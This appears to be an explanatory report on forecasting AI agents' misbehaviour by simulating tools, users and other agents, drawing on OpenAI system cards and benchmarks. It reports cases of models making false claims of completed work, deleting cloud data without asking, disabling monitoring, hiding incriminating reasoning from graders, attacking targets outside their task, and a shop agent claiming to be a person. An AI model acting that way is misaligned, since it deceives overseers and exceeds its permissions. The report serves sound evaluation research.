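Another difficulty for outside researchers is that they usually cannot read a model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering. In Williams and colleagues' analysis, the average error for GPT-5-series misalignment categories rose from 2.5 to 3.1 without it, although the difference could be due to chance. Sheahan and Carroll found that errors for concealed uncertainty roughly tripled, since a grader can hardly detect it without seeing the reasoning.

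Sheahan and Carroll then used 10,000 WildChat prompts to compare 15 models from four companies. Eleven of the models also had scores from Petri, an Anthropic auditing tool that uses invented scenarios, and the two methods ranked those 11 almost identically. This doesn't show that either ranking predicts behaviour in real use. Sheahan and Carroll acknowledge that both rankings may just reflect how good the models are in general.

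### Forecasts for later models

The method grew out of a study that Williams, Cameron Raymond and Micah Carroll published in December 2025. According to OpenAI, the approach in that study could be used to predict whether the rate of a behaviour would rise very sharply. The company then piloted the method for GPT-5.4, mainly to check for serious deterioration, and has continued to use it.

OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) still called the method experimental and warned of "sometimes significant biases". The simulation pointed to an increase in fabricated facts, but OpenAI suspected that part of the increase was not real, because its software for removing personal information from conversations may have caused the grader to flag fabrications where there were none.

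Two months later, the GPT-5.5 forecasts could no longer be checked fairly. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) explains that the company had changed its simulation too much for the new measurements to be comparable with the old forecasts. Such changes can have large effects. The harassment forecast was 56 per 100,000 turns for GPT-5.5 and 8.6 for GPT-5.6 Sol, although OpenAI expected the two models to produce about the same amount of harmful content overall. Improving a simulation can therefore make earlier forecasts impossible to verify. OpenAI could have avoided this by running the old graders once more on real conversations.

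The company ran GPT-5.5 in the new simulator on its own conversations. The median error was a factor of 1.2 for harmful content and 1.5 for misalignment. Most of the harmful-content errors were small enough to be chance, but several of the misalignment errors were too large for chance to explain. These figures measure only the environment error. As the simulator improves, more of the remaining error will come from changes in the conversations, which this check can't detect.

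The simulation predicted that GPT-5.6 Sol would produce about 40% more disallowed sexual content than GPT-5.5 and make about 30% fewer false claims of completed work. OpenAI treated a change as significant if chance alone would produce one that large less than 10% of the time, and did not correct for testing many categories, so about one in ten unchanged behaviours would appear to have changed. The simulation also found no calculator hacking. The earlier version badly underestimated this behaviour, so the result is reassuring only if the new simulator handles the browser tool correctly.

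Coding agents provided a rough check against real use. A simulation of Codex use inside OpenAI predicted that seriously unwanted actions, such as deleting data from cloud storage without asking, would be more common with GPT-5.6 Sol than with GPT-5.5. When OpenAI then monitored its employees' real use, it saw increases of similar size. However, some of the prefixes came from employees' work with an earlier version of GPT-5.6 Sol, so this was an easier test than forecasting from the old model's conversations alone.

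In a later simulation with more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, GPT-6 Astra received about 53% fewer flags for serious misbehaviour than GPT-5.6 Sol, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026). The graders relied on the model's chain of thought, where OpenAI found that Astra is less likely to reveal incriminating information. Some of the drop could therefore be due to misbehaviour the graders missed, although Astra also did better in tests that looked at its actions. OpenAI presents the result as evidence about use within the company, and employees may give the model quite different work than customers do.

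### Limits of the method

For catastrophes too rare to appear in a representative sample, Williams and colleagues suggest sampling risky conversations more heavily and then correcting for the oversampling. Suppose a failure happens once in ten million conversations, always among the 0.1% that involve managing servers. The rate within that group is one in 10,000, so 100,000 simulated server conversations should produce about ten failures. Multiplying the observed rate by 0.001 gives the overall rate. However, the developer has to know in advance which conversations are risky, and could also use that knowledge to design a stress test.

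New abilities are harder to deal with, because old conversations contain no requests that depend on them. If the next version of the coding agent can deploy software directly to customers, prefixes from a version that could not will rarely include requests to do so, and adding more of these prefixes would not help. Williams and colleagues warn that their results with successive GPT-5 models don't show that the method can handle a sudden change in what a model can do.

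The check after release can't detect errors that the graders make equally often in simulation and in real use, because the same graders produce both the forecast and the measured rate. If a grader misses half of all false reports in both settings, the forecast can look perfect even though both rates are half what they should be. Comparing a sample of the graders' decisions with careful human judgements would reveal the error.

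All of these comparisons use OpenAI's models and real rates from OpenAI's users, and OpenAI's models did most of the grading. Williams and colleagues have asked other companies to test how well public conversations predict their own models' behaviour. Another company's users might change their habits more between releases, or its simulator might be closer to its real product. Either difference could change how the method compares with assuming that nothing will change.

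## Simulating tools, files and networks for software agents

OpenAI's least accurate forecast for GPT-5.4 was for calculator hacking, and the error probably arose because the simulator handled the browser tool differently from ChatGPT. A coding agent depends on many more tools. Its next step depends on the output of its last command, which depends on files, databases, servers and websites outside the conversation. Developers call this external state. Williams and colleagues point out that one coding task can involve hundreds of tool calls that read or change it.

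Developers can rarely rebuild external state exactly. Suppose the company with the coding agent wants to replay last month's session with the checkout page. It can restore the repository from version control. But since then a colleague has closed the ticket that described the bug, the payment service has changed its error messages, and the test server, which was down that afternoon, is working again. If the agent made a false test report because the server was down, a replay on today's systems would leave out the cause.

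### The danger of live access

The company could avoid most of this guesswork by connecting the new agent to its real systems, but the test could then cause the harm the company wants to forecast, such as leaked data or deleted files. Replaying thousands of sessions would also resend real emails, and each run would change the systems that later runs depend on.

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI responded with strict controls on training and evaluations, according to its system card for GPT-6 Astra.

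If a language model writes all the tool responses, an agent can attempt an attack without harming anyone. The same card describes a test of this kind by the UK AI Security Institute, which gave Astra difficult cybersecurity tasks on a simulated network. Astra attacked targets outside its task in 60 of 499 runs when its instructions did not mention internet access, and in 2 of 500 when they ruled it out more explicitly. But Astra often considered that the network might be simulated, and sometimes identified mistakes in the simulation. The institute does not yet know how much this influenced the attacks, so the test is better evidence of what Astra can do than of how often it would attack such targets on a real network.

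### How accurately language models imitate tools

A tool simulator is a language model that stands in for real tools. It reads the agent's command and writes the output the real tool would have produced. It also has to keep track of changes. If the agent deletes a file and lists the folder ten steps later, the file should be missing from the list.

*EnvSimBench* (Liu, Hui and colleagues, 2026) tested how well seven language models simulate software tools. It used 400 tool calls from 167 small artificial environments, such as a system for managing mutual funds. For each call, the model received the state of the environment before the call, the call and the tool's code. It had to predict the tool's reply and every change to the state. A prediction counted as correct only if it exactly matched the result of running the code.

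When a call changed nothing, the models predicted the state correctly 99 to 100% of the time. When it changed something, they were right only 10 to 23% of the time. A second set, with 100 calls for each number of changes, shows how accuracy fell:

| Changes made by the call | State correct, all seven models | State correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro | Reply correct, Gemini 3.1 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 98–100% | 100% | 61% |
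| 1 | 53–81% | 81% | 95% |
| 2 | 22–39% | 39% | 90% |
| 3 | 0–30% | 30% | 96% |
| 5 | 1–6% | 5% | 87% |
| 7 | 6–24% | 24% | 89% |

The number of changes in a call only partly determines its difficulty. Calls with seven changes were easier than calls with five, probably because many of the seven-change calls repeated one simple change, such as blocking a week of consecutive dates in a calendar.

The last two columns show the most serious problem for a sandbox. With five changes, Gemini usually wrote exactly the right reply but got the new state wrong. The agent would see nothing unusual at first, but might later find that a record it had created was missing.

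The models also invented errors. In one case, four models rejected three wildlife observations that the tool should have accepted. Three of those models did so because they treated valid latitudes as invalid. In another case, the state showed that a task was still in progress, but DeepSeek-V3.2 replied that it was already complete. Mistakes like these could distort a forecast of false test reports, because an agent that meets more errors has more failures it could hide.

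Exact matching makes the models look somewhat worse than they are. Among the failures with three or more changes, 23 to 28% involved a value that exists only once the code runs, such as a timestamp, which a model can't work out from the code. A timestamp that is a few seconds off would seldom affect an agent. But about three-quarters of these failures involved no such value. Letting the models reason before answering helped only a little, and they still predicted only 19 to 25% of state-changing calls correctly. Stronger models have come out since and may do better.

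In another way, the test was easier than simulating a whole session, because Liu and colleagues gave the models the correct state before every call, so one mistake could not cause another. When a simulator has to keep track of its own changes, an early mistake can cause later ones. Even if its errors were independent and it handled each single-change call correctly 81% of the time, the best result in the table, it would get ten such calls in a row right only 12% of the time.

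Liu and colleagues also trained a much smaller model on 6,230 examples. It predicted the state correctly in 45.3% of the original 400 calls, compared with 42.3% for the best of the seven large models, but it was right only 2% of the time when a call made five changes. Running the code is more reliable where it's safe, because the computer then works out the new state exactly.

### OpenAI's four aids

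OpenAI took this approach when it simulated its own coding agents. Williams and colleagues started with about 120,000 tasks that OpenAI employees had given to Codex. GPT-5.4 had done the original work, and the researchers had GPT-5.5 redo the final turn of each task. Another copy of GPT-5.4 acted as the tool simulator, with four aids:

1. **The original trajectory**, which is the record of what GPT-5.4 did and what its tools returned. If GPT-5.5 runs the same command, the simulator can return the recorded output, and if it runs a similar one, the simulator can adapt that output. The record also preserves temporary failures such as a lost connection, which matter because unexpected tool failures often lead to misbehaviour.
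2. **The codebase at the right commit**, meaning the version of the code that existed at the time, together with any files that employees had not yet added to version control. The simulator can run commands in this copy and return real results, as long as they need no network or other external state.
3. **A database of past tool calls and responses** from other conversations. This shows the simulator what a particular tool's output usually looks like.
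4. **Read-only access to network services**, which lets the simulator look things up without changing anything.

The second aid, the copied repository, is probably the most important for the company's forecast of false test reports. The tests in the copy actually run, so the company knows whether they passed. Without the copy, a language model would have to invent the results, and the rate of false reports would partly depend on how often it invented a failure.

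The original trajectory helps less when the new agent takes a different path, and the database can show the format of a ticket but not the contents of one that nobody has looked up before. With read-only access, if the agent deletes a file from cloud storage during the simulation, the real service still lists it, so the simulator has to keep track of the deletion. Models did badly at this kind of tracking in EnvSimBench.

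Another copy of GPT-5.4 judged realism. It saw the conversation so far and two versions of the final turn, one real and one simulated, in random order, and had to pick the real one. It picked the simulated version 11.6% of the time without the aids and 49.5% of the time with all four, close to the 50% expected from guessing. The researchers had used AI agents to improve the instructions for both the simulator and the judge over eight rounds.

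Each aid they tested improved the score on its own, and the benefits appeared to add up. The first two may have provided most of the gain. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 describes a simulator that had only the original trajectory and the codebase, and the judge picked the simulated version 47.5% of the time. The comparison is rough because the tasks and instructions may also have differed.

The choice of tasks probably helped too, because Williams and colleagues sampled only tasks for which they had the full state of the code. If work on remote machines or with outside services is harder to recover, the sample will contain too little of it. The simulation would then be realistic for the tasks it includes but unrepresentative of the whole deployment.

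### Looking real is not the same as forecasting well

In its summary of the research, OpenAI calls the aids "essential to realism and therefore estimation quality". By writing "therefore", OpenAI assumes that a simulation that looks more real also gives better forecasts, which is plausible but can't be established from a judge's score.

Suppose the company's tool simulator always reports that the tests passed, in exactly the right format. A judge has no reason to suspect a passing test, so it may pick the simulated run half the time. But an agent whose tests always pass never has a failed test to lie about, so the forecast rate of false reports will be far too low. Now suppose the simulator's only error is using the wrong date format in its log entries. A judge may spot every simulated run, which gives the simulator a terrible realism score, but the forecast is still good because the agent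 ignores the dates and behaves as it would in real use.

The score also says very little about rare behaviour. Suppose the judge recognises a share *d* of the simulated runs and guesses on the rest. The share of simulated runs that it picks as real is then

*w* = (1 − *d*) ÷ 2

A score of 11.6% means the judge recognises about 77% of the simulated runs, and a score of 49.5% means it recognises 1%. In a later simulation with GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's monitor flagged serious misbehaviour in 73 of 54,218 tasks, or 0.135%. If those 73 runs had been obviously fake and all the others perfect, the score would have fallen only from 50% to 49.93%. A simulator could therefore fail in every run that matters most and still score almost perfectly.

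Such failures are plausible because serious misbehaviour often involves the systems that are hardest to simulate. OpenAI's examples include deleting data from cloud storage, disabling monitoring and uploading sensitive files to unapproved services. The simulator can't safely carry out any of these actions on a live system, and a copy of the repository doesn't show how that system would respond.

The score depends on the judge as well as the simulator. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) used GPT-5.6 Sol as the judge instead of GPT-5.4, and the new judge picked the simulated version 42% of the time. In the Astra simulation, the same judge picked it 42.6% of the time, which by the formula above means it recognised about 15% of the simulated runs. The simulator may have become worse, but the stronger judge may also have detected flaws that GPT-5.4 missed. In the original experiment, GPT-5.4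 was both simulator and judge, so it may have missed its own typical mistakes.

Two simulations with similar realism scores can also give different rates for the same model. According to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*, the longest bar in the GPT-5.6 forecast chart of serious misbehaviour stood at about 0.25% of coding tasks. That bar is apparently for GPT-5.6 Sol. Two months later, the simulation for the Astra card put GPT-5.6 Sol's total rate of serious misbehaviour at 0.135%. OpenAI had changed the task sample and the list of misbehaviours between the two simulations, so both figures could be right. But the realism scores, 42% and 42.6%, were too close to indicate a difference that large.

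A judge and an agent may also notice different things. Astra's reasoning showed awareness of being evaluated in 9.6% of its simulated runs and GPT-5.6 Sol's in 2.8%, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic. OpenAI considers the judge's score more informative than this comparison because the original traffic came from several models. That is fair, but the judge's score doesn't measure whether the tested agent becomes suspicious. More reassuringly, according to the same card, Astra and GPT-5.6 Sol thought about how they would be graded or monitored almost equally often in simulation and in real use.

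### Comparing simulated rates with real ones

A better test is to measure the environment error by running a model on its own past tasks. Williams and colleagues did this for GPT-5.4's coding work. The simulated and real rates were similar in each category ("just about, within error bars", according to OpenAI). This is the best published evidence that the tool simulator preserves a coding agent's behavior.

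One weakness of this check is that GPT-5.4 will often repeat what it did the first time, so the simulator can copy many responses from the original record. A new model is more likely to try something different, so the simulator would have to guess more. The check therefore probably overstates how well the simulator would work for a new model, especially one whose behaviour has changed a lot.

The check is also not sensitive to rare behaviour. The GPT-5.5 system card put the rate of serious misbehaviour at 0.01% for both GPT-5.4 and GPT-5.5. At that rate, 120,000 runs would contain about 12 cases, and two counts of that size would differ by a factor of two or more about one time in ten by chance. Milder problems are much easier to check. In the Astra simulation, the monitor flagged low-severity misbehaviour, such as overstating confidence, in 13.6% of Astra's runs and 19.5% of GPT-5.6 Sol's,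 so even a few thousand runs would give fairly precise rates.

OpenAI forecast that GPT-5.5 would misbehave slightly more than GPT-5.4 in several categories. The new model more often treated existing work as its own, ignored limits on what it could change in the code, or took action when the user had only asked a question. Williams and colleagues published these forecasts without the rates later seen in real use, so readers can't tell how accurate they were. OpenAI also gave no real-use figures for GPT-5.6 Sol, although it said the increases in real use were similar in size to the simulated ones.

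To test whether realism scores are a useful guide to accuracy, researchers could repeat the GPT-5.4 check with each aid removed in turn. For each version of the simulator, they would measure the realism score and the error in the misbehaviour rate. If versions with higher scores also had smaller errors, developers could use the score as a convenient substitute for real outcomes. If removing network access hardly changed the score but doubled the error for data leaks, they would know not to rely on the score.

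The other measurement would test single tool responses. The company could take 10,000 tool calls from its logs, hide the real outputs and have the simulator write its own, without access to the original trajectory, which contains the real ones. It would then show the agent the real output in one run and the simulated output in another, and compare what the agent did next. Some wrong outputs would make no difference to the agent, so the ones to fix first are those that might change whether it reported a failed test honestly. The company would need several runs with each output, because an agent can respond differently to the same output.

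### Frozen copies and live systems

A frozen copy holds an environment as it was at one moment. Examples include OpenAI's copied codebase and saved web pages that an agent can browse offline. Every agent tested on a frozen copy starts from the same state, and its mistakes can't harm anyone. But the copy becomes outdated as the real system changes.

Combining frozen and live parts can introduce contradictions. Suppose that in June the company replays a task from March, with the March version of its code and read-only access to its live ticket tracker. The user asks the agent to fix an open bug, but the tracker shows that someone closed the ticket in April. Although the code and the tracker are both accurate, the agent faces a contradiction that the original agent never saw. The tool simulator could hide the update, but only if it detects that the ticket has changed since March.

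In OpenAI's comparisons, GPT-5.4's simulated rates were close to the real ones for coding tasks but far too low for calculator hacking, which involves the browser. This suggests that code is easier to reproduce than the web, although the two comparisons involved different products and different versions of the simulator.

The company could measure the difference by giving the same agent the same tasks on live websites and on copies saved that day, then repeating both tests three months later with the same copies. Suppose the agent's answers contain an invented fact 6% of the time on the live sites in both tests, but 5% of the time on the new copies and 3% on the old ones. The copies' age then lowers the rate more than copying itself does, so the company should save new copies more often before it tries to make each copy more detailed. This comparison is safest for tasks in which the agent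 only reads public pages. For tasks that change something, such as placing an order, the company would need test accounts on the real service so that mistakes affect only test data.

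## Simulating the people and other agents around an AI agent

A developer can copy the repository that a coding agent works on, but not the user who asked for the work. Replaying the user's old messages has limited use, because each one responds to something the old version of the agent did. If the user wrote "don't commit yet" because the old version had committed its changes too early, the message makes no sense if the new version waited. OpenAI saw no clear gain from simulating further turns of ordinary chat, but a long coding task often depends on what the user says next. To continue such a session, developers usually have another language model play the user.

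### How a language model plays a user

The developer gives the model a person's identity and goals, and asks it to write only that person's messages. For example, in τ-bench, a widely used test of customer-service agents, the simulated customer gets a short instruction, such as to exchange a keyboard for one with clicky switches. The agent sees only what the customer writes, and has to follow the shop's policies while using tools to look up and change orders. At the end, a program checks whether the order database matches the one correct result.

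Developers can add several kinds of detail to a simulated user:

- **Persona.** This can be a few facts, such as age and income, or a life story with hobbies and a writing style.
- **Goals.** Kim, Wu and Kim (2026), in *SWE-WhatIf*, extract from a recorded coding session the outcomes the user wanted, the criteria for accepting the work, and the conditions that led the user to raise each request. The simulated user then objects to an early commit only if the new agent makes one.
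- **Memory.** The software stores past events as text and adds the most relevant, recent or important ones to the model's prompt before it writes.
- **Mistakes and moods.** The prompt may tell the model to forget an order number or lose patience.
- **Tools.** *VISTA* (2026), a toolkit for simulating users, gives the customers of an education company eight mock tools, including one for rescheduling.
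- **Social ties.** Simulated people can talk to one another and pass on information, some of it false.

Most of these details need numbers that few developers have measured, such as how often real customers forget their order numbers.

### The same agent with simulated and real customers

Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks*, replaced τ-bench's simulated customers with 451 people. They collected three conversations for each of 165 airline and retail tasks, then ran the same tasks with 31 simulators. The agent, which was always GPT-5.2, succeeded in 63.6% of tasks with people and in up to 77.8% with simulators. Its success rate was higher with most of the general-purpose models that simulated customers than with people.

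The customers GPT-4o simulated were too easy to serve. About 29% of people's messages had three words or fewer, compared with 1% of GPT-4o's, and GPT-4o was polite three times as often. In one task, a person returning an air purifier typed fragments and needed eight turns, while GPT-4o wrote full sentences, volunteered the details and finished in three.

Yet the simulators that behaved most like people did not always predict success best. To measure this, the researchers sorted the tasks into five bands of difficulty and calculated

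calibration error = Σ (*n*_b ÷ *N*) × |*s*_b − *h*_b|

Here *n*_b is the number of tasks in band *b*, *N* is the total number of tasks, and *s*_b and *h*_b are the agent's success rates with simulated and real customers. As with tool simulators, a simulated customer that seems realistic does not reliably give a good forecast. GPT-4o had one of the least human writing styles, but its error was only 0.096, close to the 0.081 by which groups of people differed from one another. GPT-5.1 reacted most like people when a conversation went badly, but its error was 0.172.

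All these rates rely on τ-bench's automatic check, but participants considered the task successful in 71% of the conversations that the check marked as failures. The comparison between real and simulated customers is still fair, though neither rate is a good measure of how satisfied customers would be.

An average can also hide large errors. *Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) used 18 τ-bench retail tasks, chosen to include three at each of six success rates, from 0% to 100%, over five simulated runs, so the simulated average was 50%. With people in the United States, the same GPT-4o agent succeeded 45.2% of the time, which is fairly close. But it succeeded in 31% of attempts at the tasks it had always failed in simulation, and in only 39% at those where it had succeeded 60% of the time, and these errors partly cancelled in the average.

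Some of the first gap may be luck, since an agent can fail a possible task five times in a row. Luck is a poor explanation for the second gap, because repeating the simulation would probably have moved the 60% tasks towards the average of about 68% for all the retail tasks, not down to 39%.

The match also depended on who the customers were. The agent succeeded 50.6% of the time with white speakers of Standard American English and 39.4% with Black speakers of African American Vernacular English. A simulation that gives 50% is within one point for the first group but about 11 points too high for the second. Changing the model that played the customer affected the success rate almost as much. Across all 115 retail tasks, the agent succeeded 67% of the time with Claude Sonnet 3.7 as the customer and 76% with Sonnet 4.5.

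Conversations with simulated customers also failed for different reasons than conversations with real ones. Seshadri and colleagues read 45 failed conversations of each type and judged who was responsible. The agent alone was at fault in 49% of the simulated failures but only 24% of the real ones. Real customers had more often misunderstood something or left something out. A developer working only from the simulation would try to make the agent more accurate, but the agent may need to get better at noticing that a customer is confused.

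### When richer personas help

Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried to fix the faults they had found by writing a more detailed persona. It told GPT-5-mini to reveal information gradually, vary its tone, express uncertainty, push back and show frustration after errors. They compared it with the standard prompt on 50 tasks:

| | People | Standard prompt | Detailed persona |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polite messages | 11% | 44% | 28% |
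| Share of words in the first two messages | 32% | 43% | 38% |
| Messages expressing uncertainty | 6% | 7% | 13% |
| Messages changing approach | 12% | 8% | 6% |
| Messages containing a long dash | 1.7% | 59% | 73% |
| Calibration error | – | 0.18 | 0.29 |

The persona made the simulated customers less polite and less eager to explain everything at once, as intended. But it made other habits less realistic, and the forecast of the agent's success got worse. The experiment shows that correcting the most obvious faults isn't enough, but it was small and used only one model, so it doesn't rule out a better prompt.

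Seshadri and colleagues added much less detail, only a typical local name and a home city. This reduced the calibration error by 7.9 percentage points for Indian users, increased it by 8.6 points for Kenyan users and hardly changed it for Nigerian users. The conversations contained no obvious cultural references, so a developer could not have told from reading them which persona to trust.

*How Well Can LLM Agents Simulate End-User Security and Privacy Attitudes and Behaviors?* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) compared four levels of persona detail on 30 tests based on earlier studies of people. The simplest personas contained only demographic facts, and the most tailored described beliefs relevant to the particular test. Average scores were almost identical, between 58.7 and 59.5 out of 100. The most tailored personas did worst on attitudes because they made the simulated people alike. When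 asked whether they shred or burn personal documents, 754 of 759 simulated people gave the strongest possible answer. When the personas described their views on privacy more generally, 461 gave that answer, and many of the others mentioned practical obstacles such as not owning a shredder.

The tailored personas scored highest on behaviour, by about two points, but this may not mean they were more accurate. The behaviour score rises with the size of the simulated effect, whatever its size in the original study, so a persona that makes simulated people overreact gets a higher score.

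More detail clearly helped in another study, *SimulatorArena* (Dou, Galley and colleagues, 2025), which collected 909 conversations in which people used one of nine AI assistants to solve maths problems or write documents. It then gave simulated users profiles covering what the person knew, what they wanted from the document and how they wrote. The correlation between ratings from simulated and real conversations rose from 0.61 to 0.77 for maths and from 0.55 to 0.70 for documents. The best profile for maths mainly described how the person interacted, while the full profile worked best for documents.

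The difference is probably because Dou and colleagues extracted each profile from a real person's conversation, whereas most of the other personas were informed guesses. However, the simulated user then had to reproduce the outcome of that same conversation, which is easier than predicting what a new user will do. It would make sense for the company with the coding agent to measure from its logs how often users ignore a question or ask to see the test output, and to give simulated users those habits rather than invented hobbies, which are unlikely to help.

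### Whether simulated users rank agents correctly

Neither τ-bench study can show whether simulated customers rank agents correctly, because real people interacted with only one agent in each. Dou and colleagues used several assistants, but their correlations are across 27 combinations of assistant and difficulty level or document type. If hard problems lower every assistant's ratings, a simulator can get a good correlation without being very good at telling assistants apart.

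Zhou, Hsu and colleagues (2026), in *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents*, tested rankings more directly. They used six simulators to rebuild 351 real sessions in which people had worked with agents on things like web apps and games. The SimulatorArena simulator produced the agent ranking that agreed best with a reference ranking. Another simulator, based on detailed profiles of the original users, more closely matched the overall pattern of user behaviour and individual users' goals. A developer choosing between agents might therefore prefer a simulator that is not the most lifelike.

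The researchers also deliberately introduced ten faults into a simulator to test whether existing quality scores would detect them. For example, they told simulated users to approve broken work or to favour one agent. Four existing sets of scores each detected at most six of the ten faults. None detected the favouritism, even though it changed the agents' ranks. The researchers' own scores detected all ten, but the researchers had designed both the scores and the faults.

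For coding agents, SWE-WhatIf replayed 58 recorded tasks with five models. Its ranking of the models was closer to one from real users on Agent Arena, a site that compares agents, than to other published rankings. This is encouraging but weak evidence, because there were only five models and the two rankings used different tasks. Which model came first also depended on how users gave their instructions, such as whether they explained everything at the start, so an unrepresentative mix of simulated users can put the wrong model first even if each simulated user is accurate.

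The errors in Kim and colleagues' simulated users could also affect how often an agent makes false test reports. In about half of the replays, their simulated user asked for extra work that the real user had never requested, such as running the checks again. A simulator that followed a script of the user's old messages instead passively accepted what the agent did, or just told it to continue, at some point in 96% of its replays. Compared with a real user, an agent might make fewer false reports to the first simulator, which keeps checking, and more to the second.

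Making simulated users harder to deal with doesn't necessarily make them more realistic. According to the survey *Bridging the Agent-World Gap* (2026), Naous and colleagues trained models to write like users and found that assistants performed noticeably worse with these simulated users. The survey takes this as a sign that ordinary simulators hide assistants' weaknesses. But when Zhou, Sun and colleagues tried UserLM-8B, a model trained to play users, it sometimes introduced itself as the customer-service agent. They attribute the agent's lower success with such models to the models' difficulty following instructions.

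### Calibration in Amazon's marketing tests

*Can AI Agents Simulate A/B Test Outcomes?* (Hut and Masoero, 2026) studied simulated customers at Amazon. An A/B test shows two versions of something to randomly chosen customers and compares what they do. The researchers simulated 67 past comparisons of marketing material, each with 1,000 customers based on the profiles of real people who had been in the test. Every simulated customer saw both versions. No AI agent was tested, so the study provides no direct evidence about forecasting an agent's behaviour. But it shows how much calibration can achieve without adding detail to the personas.

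Before calibration, the simulation got the direction of the effect right 70% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. But the simulated customers overreacted, and the average error was several times as large as the typical real effect. When the researchers sorted the results into "launch", "harmful" and "inconclusive", the simulated and real results fell into the same category only 41% of the time, compared with 33% for chance.

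They then calibrated the simulated clicks with data from before each test:

1. They simulated customers in the earlier period, showed them only the existing material, and hid their real clicks from the model.
2. They compared simulated with real clicks and fitted a curve that corrects one to the other.
3. They applied the same curve to the simulated test.

The usual curve for this method, called Platt scaling, is

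corrected probability = 1 ÷ (1 + *e*^−(*a* + *b* × simulated score))

with *a* and *b* chosen to fit the earlier data. On the 16 tests where they tried it, squared prediction error fell about 77-fold, after they had subtracted the noise in the real measurements. This means that the typical error became almost nine times smaller.

The improvement is less impressive than it sounds because most of the real effects were small. Suppose a new banner raises clicks by 1% and the simulation predicts 9%. Predicting no effect would cut the squared error from 64 to 1 without any simulation. Hut and Masoero don't compare their calibrated forecasts with this baseline. This kind of calibration also mainly changes the size of a forecast, so it would do little for the 30% of tests where the simulation predicted the wrong direction.

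Even so, fitting two numbers to real behaviour corrected an error that the customers' profiles had not prevented. Calibration barely improved OpenAI's forecasts, probably because their errors varied more from one release to the next.

### A simulated vending machine and a real shop

Two projects from 2025 show what can happen when a simulation leaves out conversation with customers. In Vending-Bench, a simulation by the testing company Andon Labs, a language model runs a vending machine business over a long period. The model orders stock by email, sets prices and pays a daily fee, while equations determine how much customers buy. Even models that usually made money sometimes misread a delivery schedule or forgot an order and never recovered. In one run, a model decided that its business had closed and tried to report the continuing daily fee to the FBI.

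In Project Vend, Anthropic and Andon Labs then had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop lost money. Employees talked the agent into discounts over chat, and it gave some items away and sold others below cost. At one point, it claimed to be a person and said it would make deliveries wearing a blazer.

The simulation had already shown models losing track of their situation over long periods, which gave some warning of that episode. It could not have revealed that the agent gave discounts too readily, because it represented demand with an equation and had no customers who could bargain. A more precise demand curve would not have helped, but even a crude simulated customer who kept asking for a lower price might have. This comparison is informal, because it involves one real shop whose customers worked for an AI company and probably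 enjoyed testing the agent more than most shoppers would.

### Groups of simulated people and agents

Many companies want to use several agents that work together. Suppose a company adds one agent to review its coding agent's work and another to release that work to customers. A false test report then does damage only if the reviewing agent accepts it, so the company has to predict how the agents will behave together. Reid and colleagues describe simulation as the main method for testing such systems before deployment, because agents that are safe individually aren't necessarily safe as a group. Agents may reinforce one another's mistakes, and agents built on the same model may all fail on the same input.

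But Reid and colleagues warn that complex simulations are hard to calibrate, and this applies especially to groups. A group of *n* participants has *n*(*n* − 1) ÷ 2 pairs that might interact, so three participants have 3 pairs and ten have 45. To simulate ten colleagues, the company has to know who trusts whom and who answers whose questions. It probably has logs for only a few of these relationships, and many different simulation settings could match those logs.

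The problem is smaller when the other participants are the company's own AI agents. The company can then run the real reviewer and release agent, with the same prompts and tools they will have in deployment, instead of guessing how they behave. Reid and colleagues warn that small changes in a prompt's wording can change what a group of agents does, so an approximate copy of the reviewer may not be good enough.

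With simulated people, errors can spread. Taillandier, Zucker and colleagues (2026), in *From the Fluency Fallacy to the Micro-to-Macro Validity Gap*, a review of social simulations, distinguish three possibilities. An error may stay in proportion to its original size, or it may grow as people repeat it to one another. Or the whole group may drift towards the opinions that the underlying model gives by default. This drift is hard to notice because the results look stable. To detect it, the review proposes tracking

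homogenisation = 1 − Var(*X*_t) ÷ Var(*X*_0)

where *X*_t is the participants' opinions after *t* rounds of discussion. If the variance falls from 4 to 1, the index is 0.75. Real teams also come to agree, so the company would have to compare this figure with one from its own meetings.

Simulated people can lack variety even before they start talking. Wu, Peng and colleagues (2026), in *LLM-Based Social Simulations Require a Boundary*, say that language models tend to act as an "average persona". In a number-guessing game, GPT-4 favoured the same popular numbers as people (33, 50 and 66) but chose other numbers much less often than people did. Wu and colleagues reviewed 21 social simulations and found that fewer than half had checked whether behaviour varied enough, and most of those that checked had less variety than real populations. This matters for rare failures, which may depend on an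 unusual user whom an average persona would never resemble. Wu and colleagues also warn that trying to copy a society exactly adds parameters and assumptions, which create a risk of overfitting.

Supporters of detailed simulations have a good counterargument, part of which Wu and colleagues accept. A simulation can get a group's behaviour right even when it models the individuals crudely. In the economist Thomas Schelling's model of housing, simple rules about when people move are enough to produce segregated neighbourhoods, and a version with language models gave the same result. Supporters can also point out that leaving out the group doesn't make the forecast safer, because doing so assumes that the interactions have no effect.

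Both sides can be right, because they often have different uses in mind. Schelling's model shows why segregation can happen, but it doesn't predict how segregated a particular city will be. Taillandier and colleagues consider it defensible, under certain conditions, to explore possibilities with language-model simulations, but say that current methods don't support precise numerical forecasts. For the company, a simulated team could show that the reviewer accepts false reports when several colleagues seem confident, but it would be a poor basis for predicting a rate such as 3 times per 100,000 turns.

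In their review, Taillandier and colleagues propose a test of whether the interaction is worth simulating, though they haven't tried it yet. Researchers replace the language models with simple participants who make each choice as often as the models do but ignore one another. If the group result hardly changes, the conversations add little to the forecast. COMPLEX similarly advises testing the effect of removing a component.

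### When people change their behaviour after release

Users tend to change their habits in response to a new agent, which is an example of a problem economists call the Lucas critique. In 1976, Robert Lucas argued that patterns in past data are an unreliable guide to the effects of a new policy, because people made their past choices under the old policy and will adjust to the new one.

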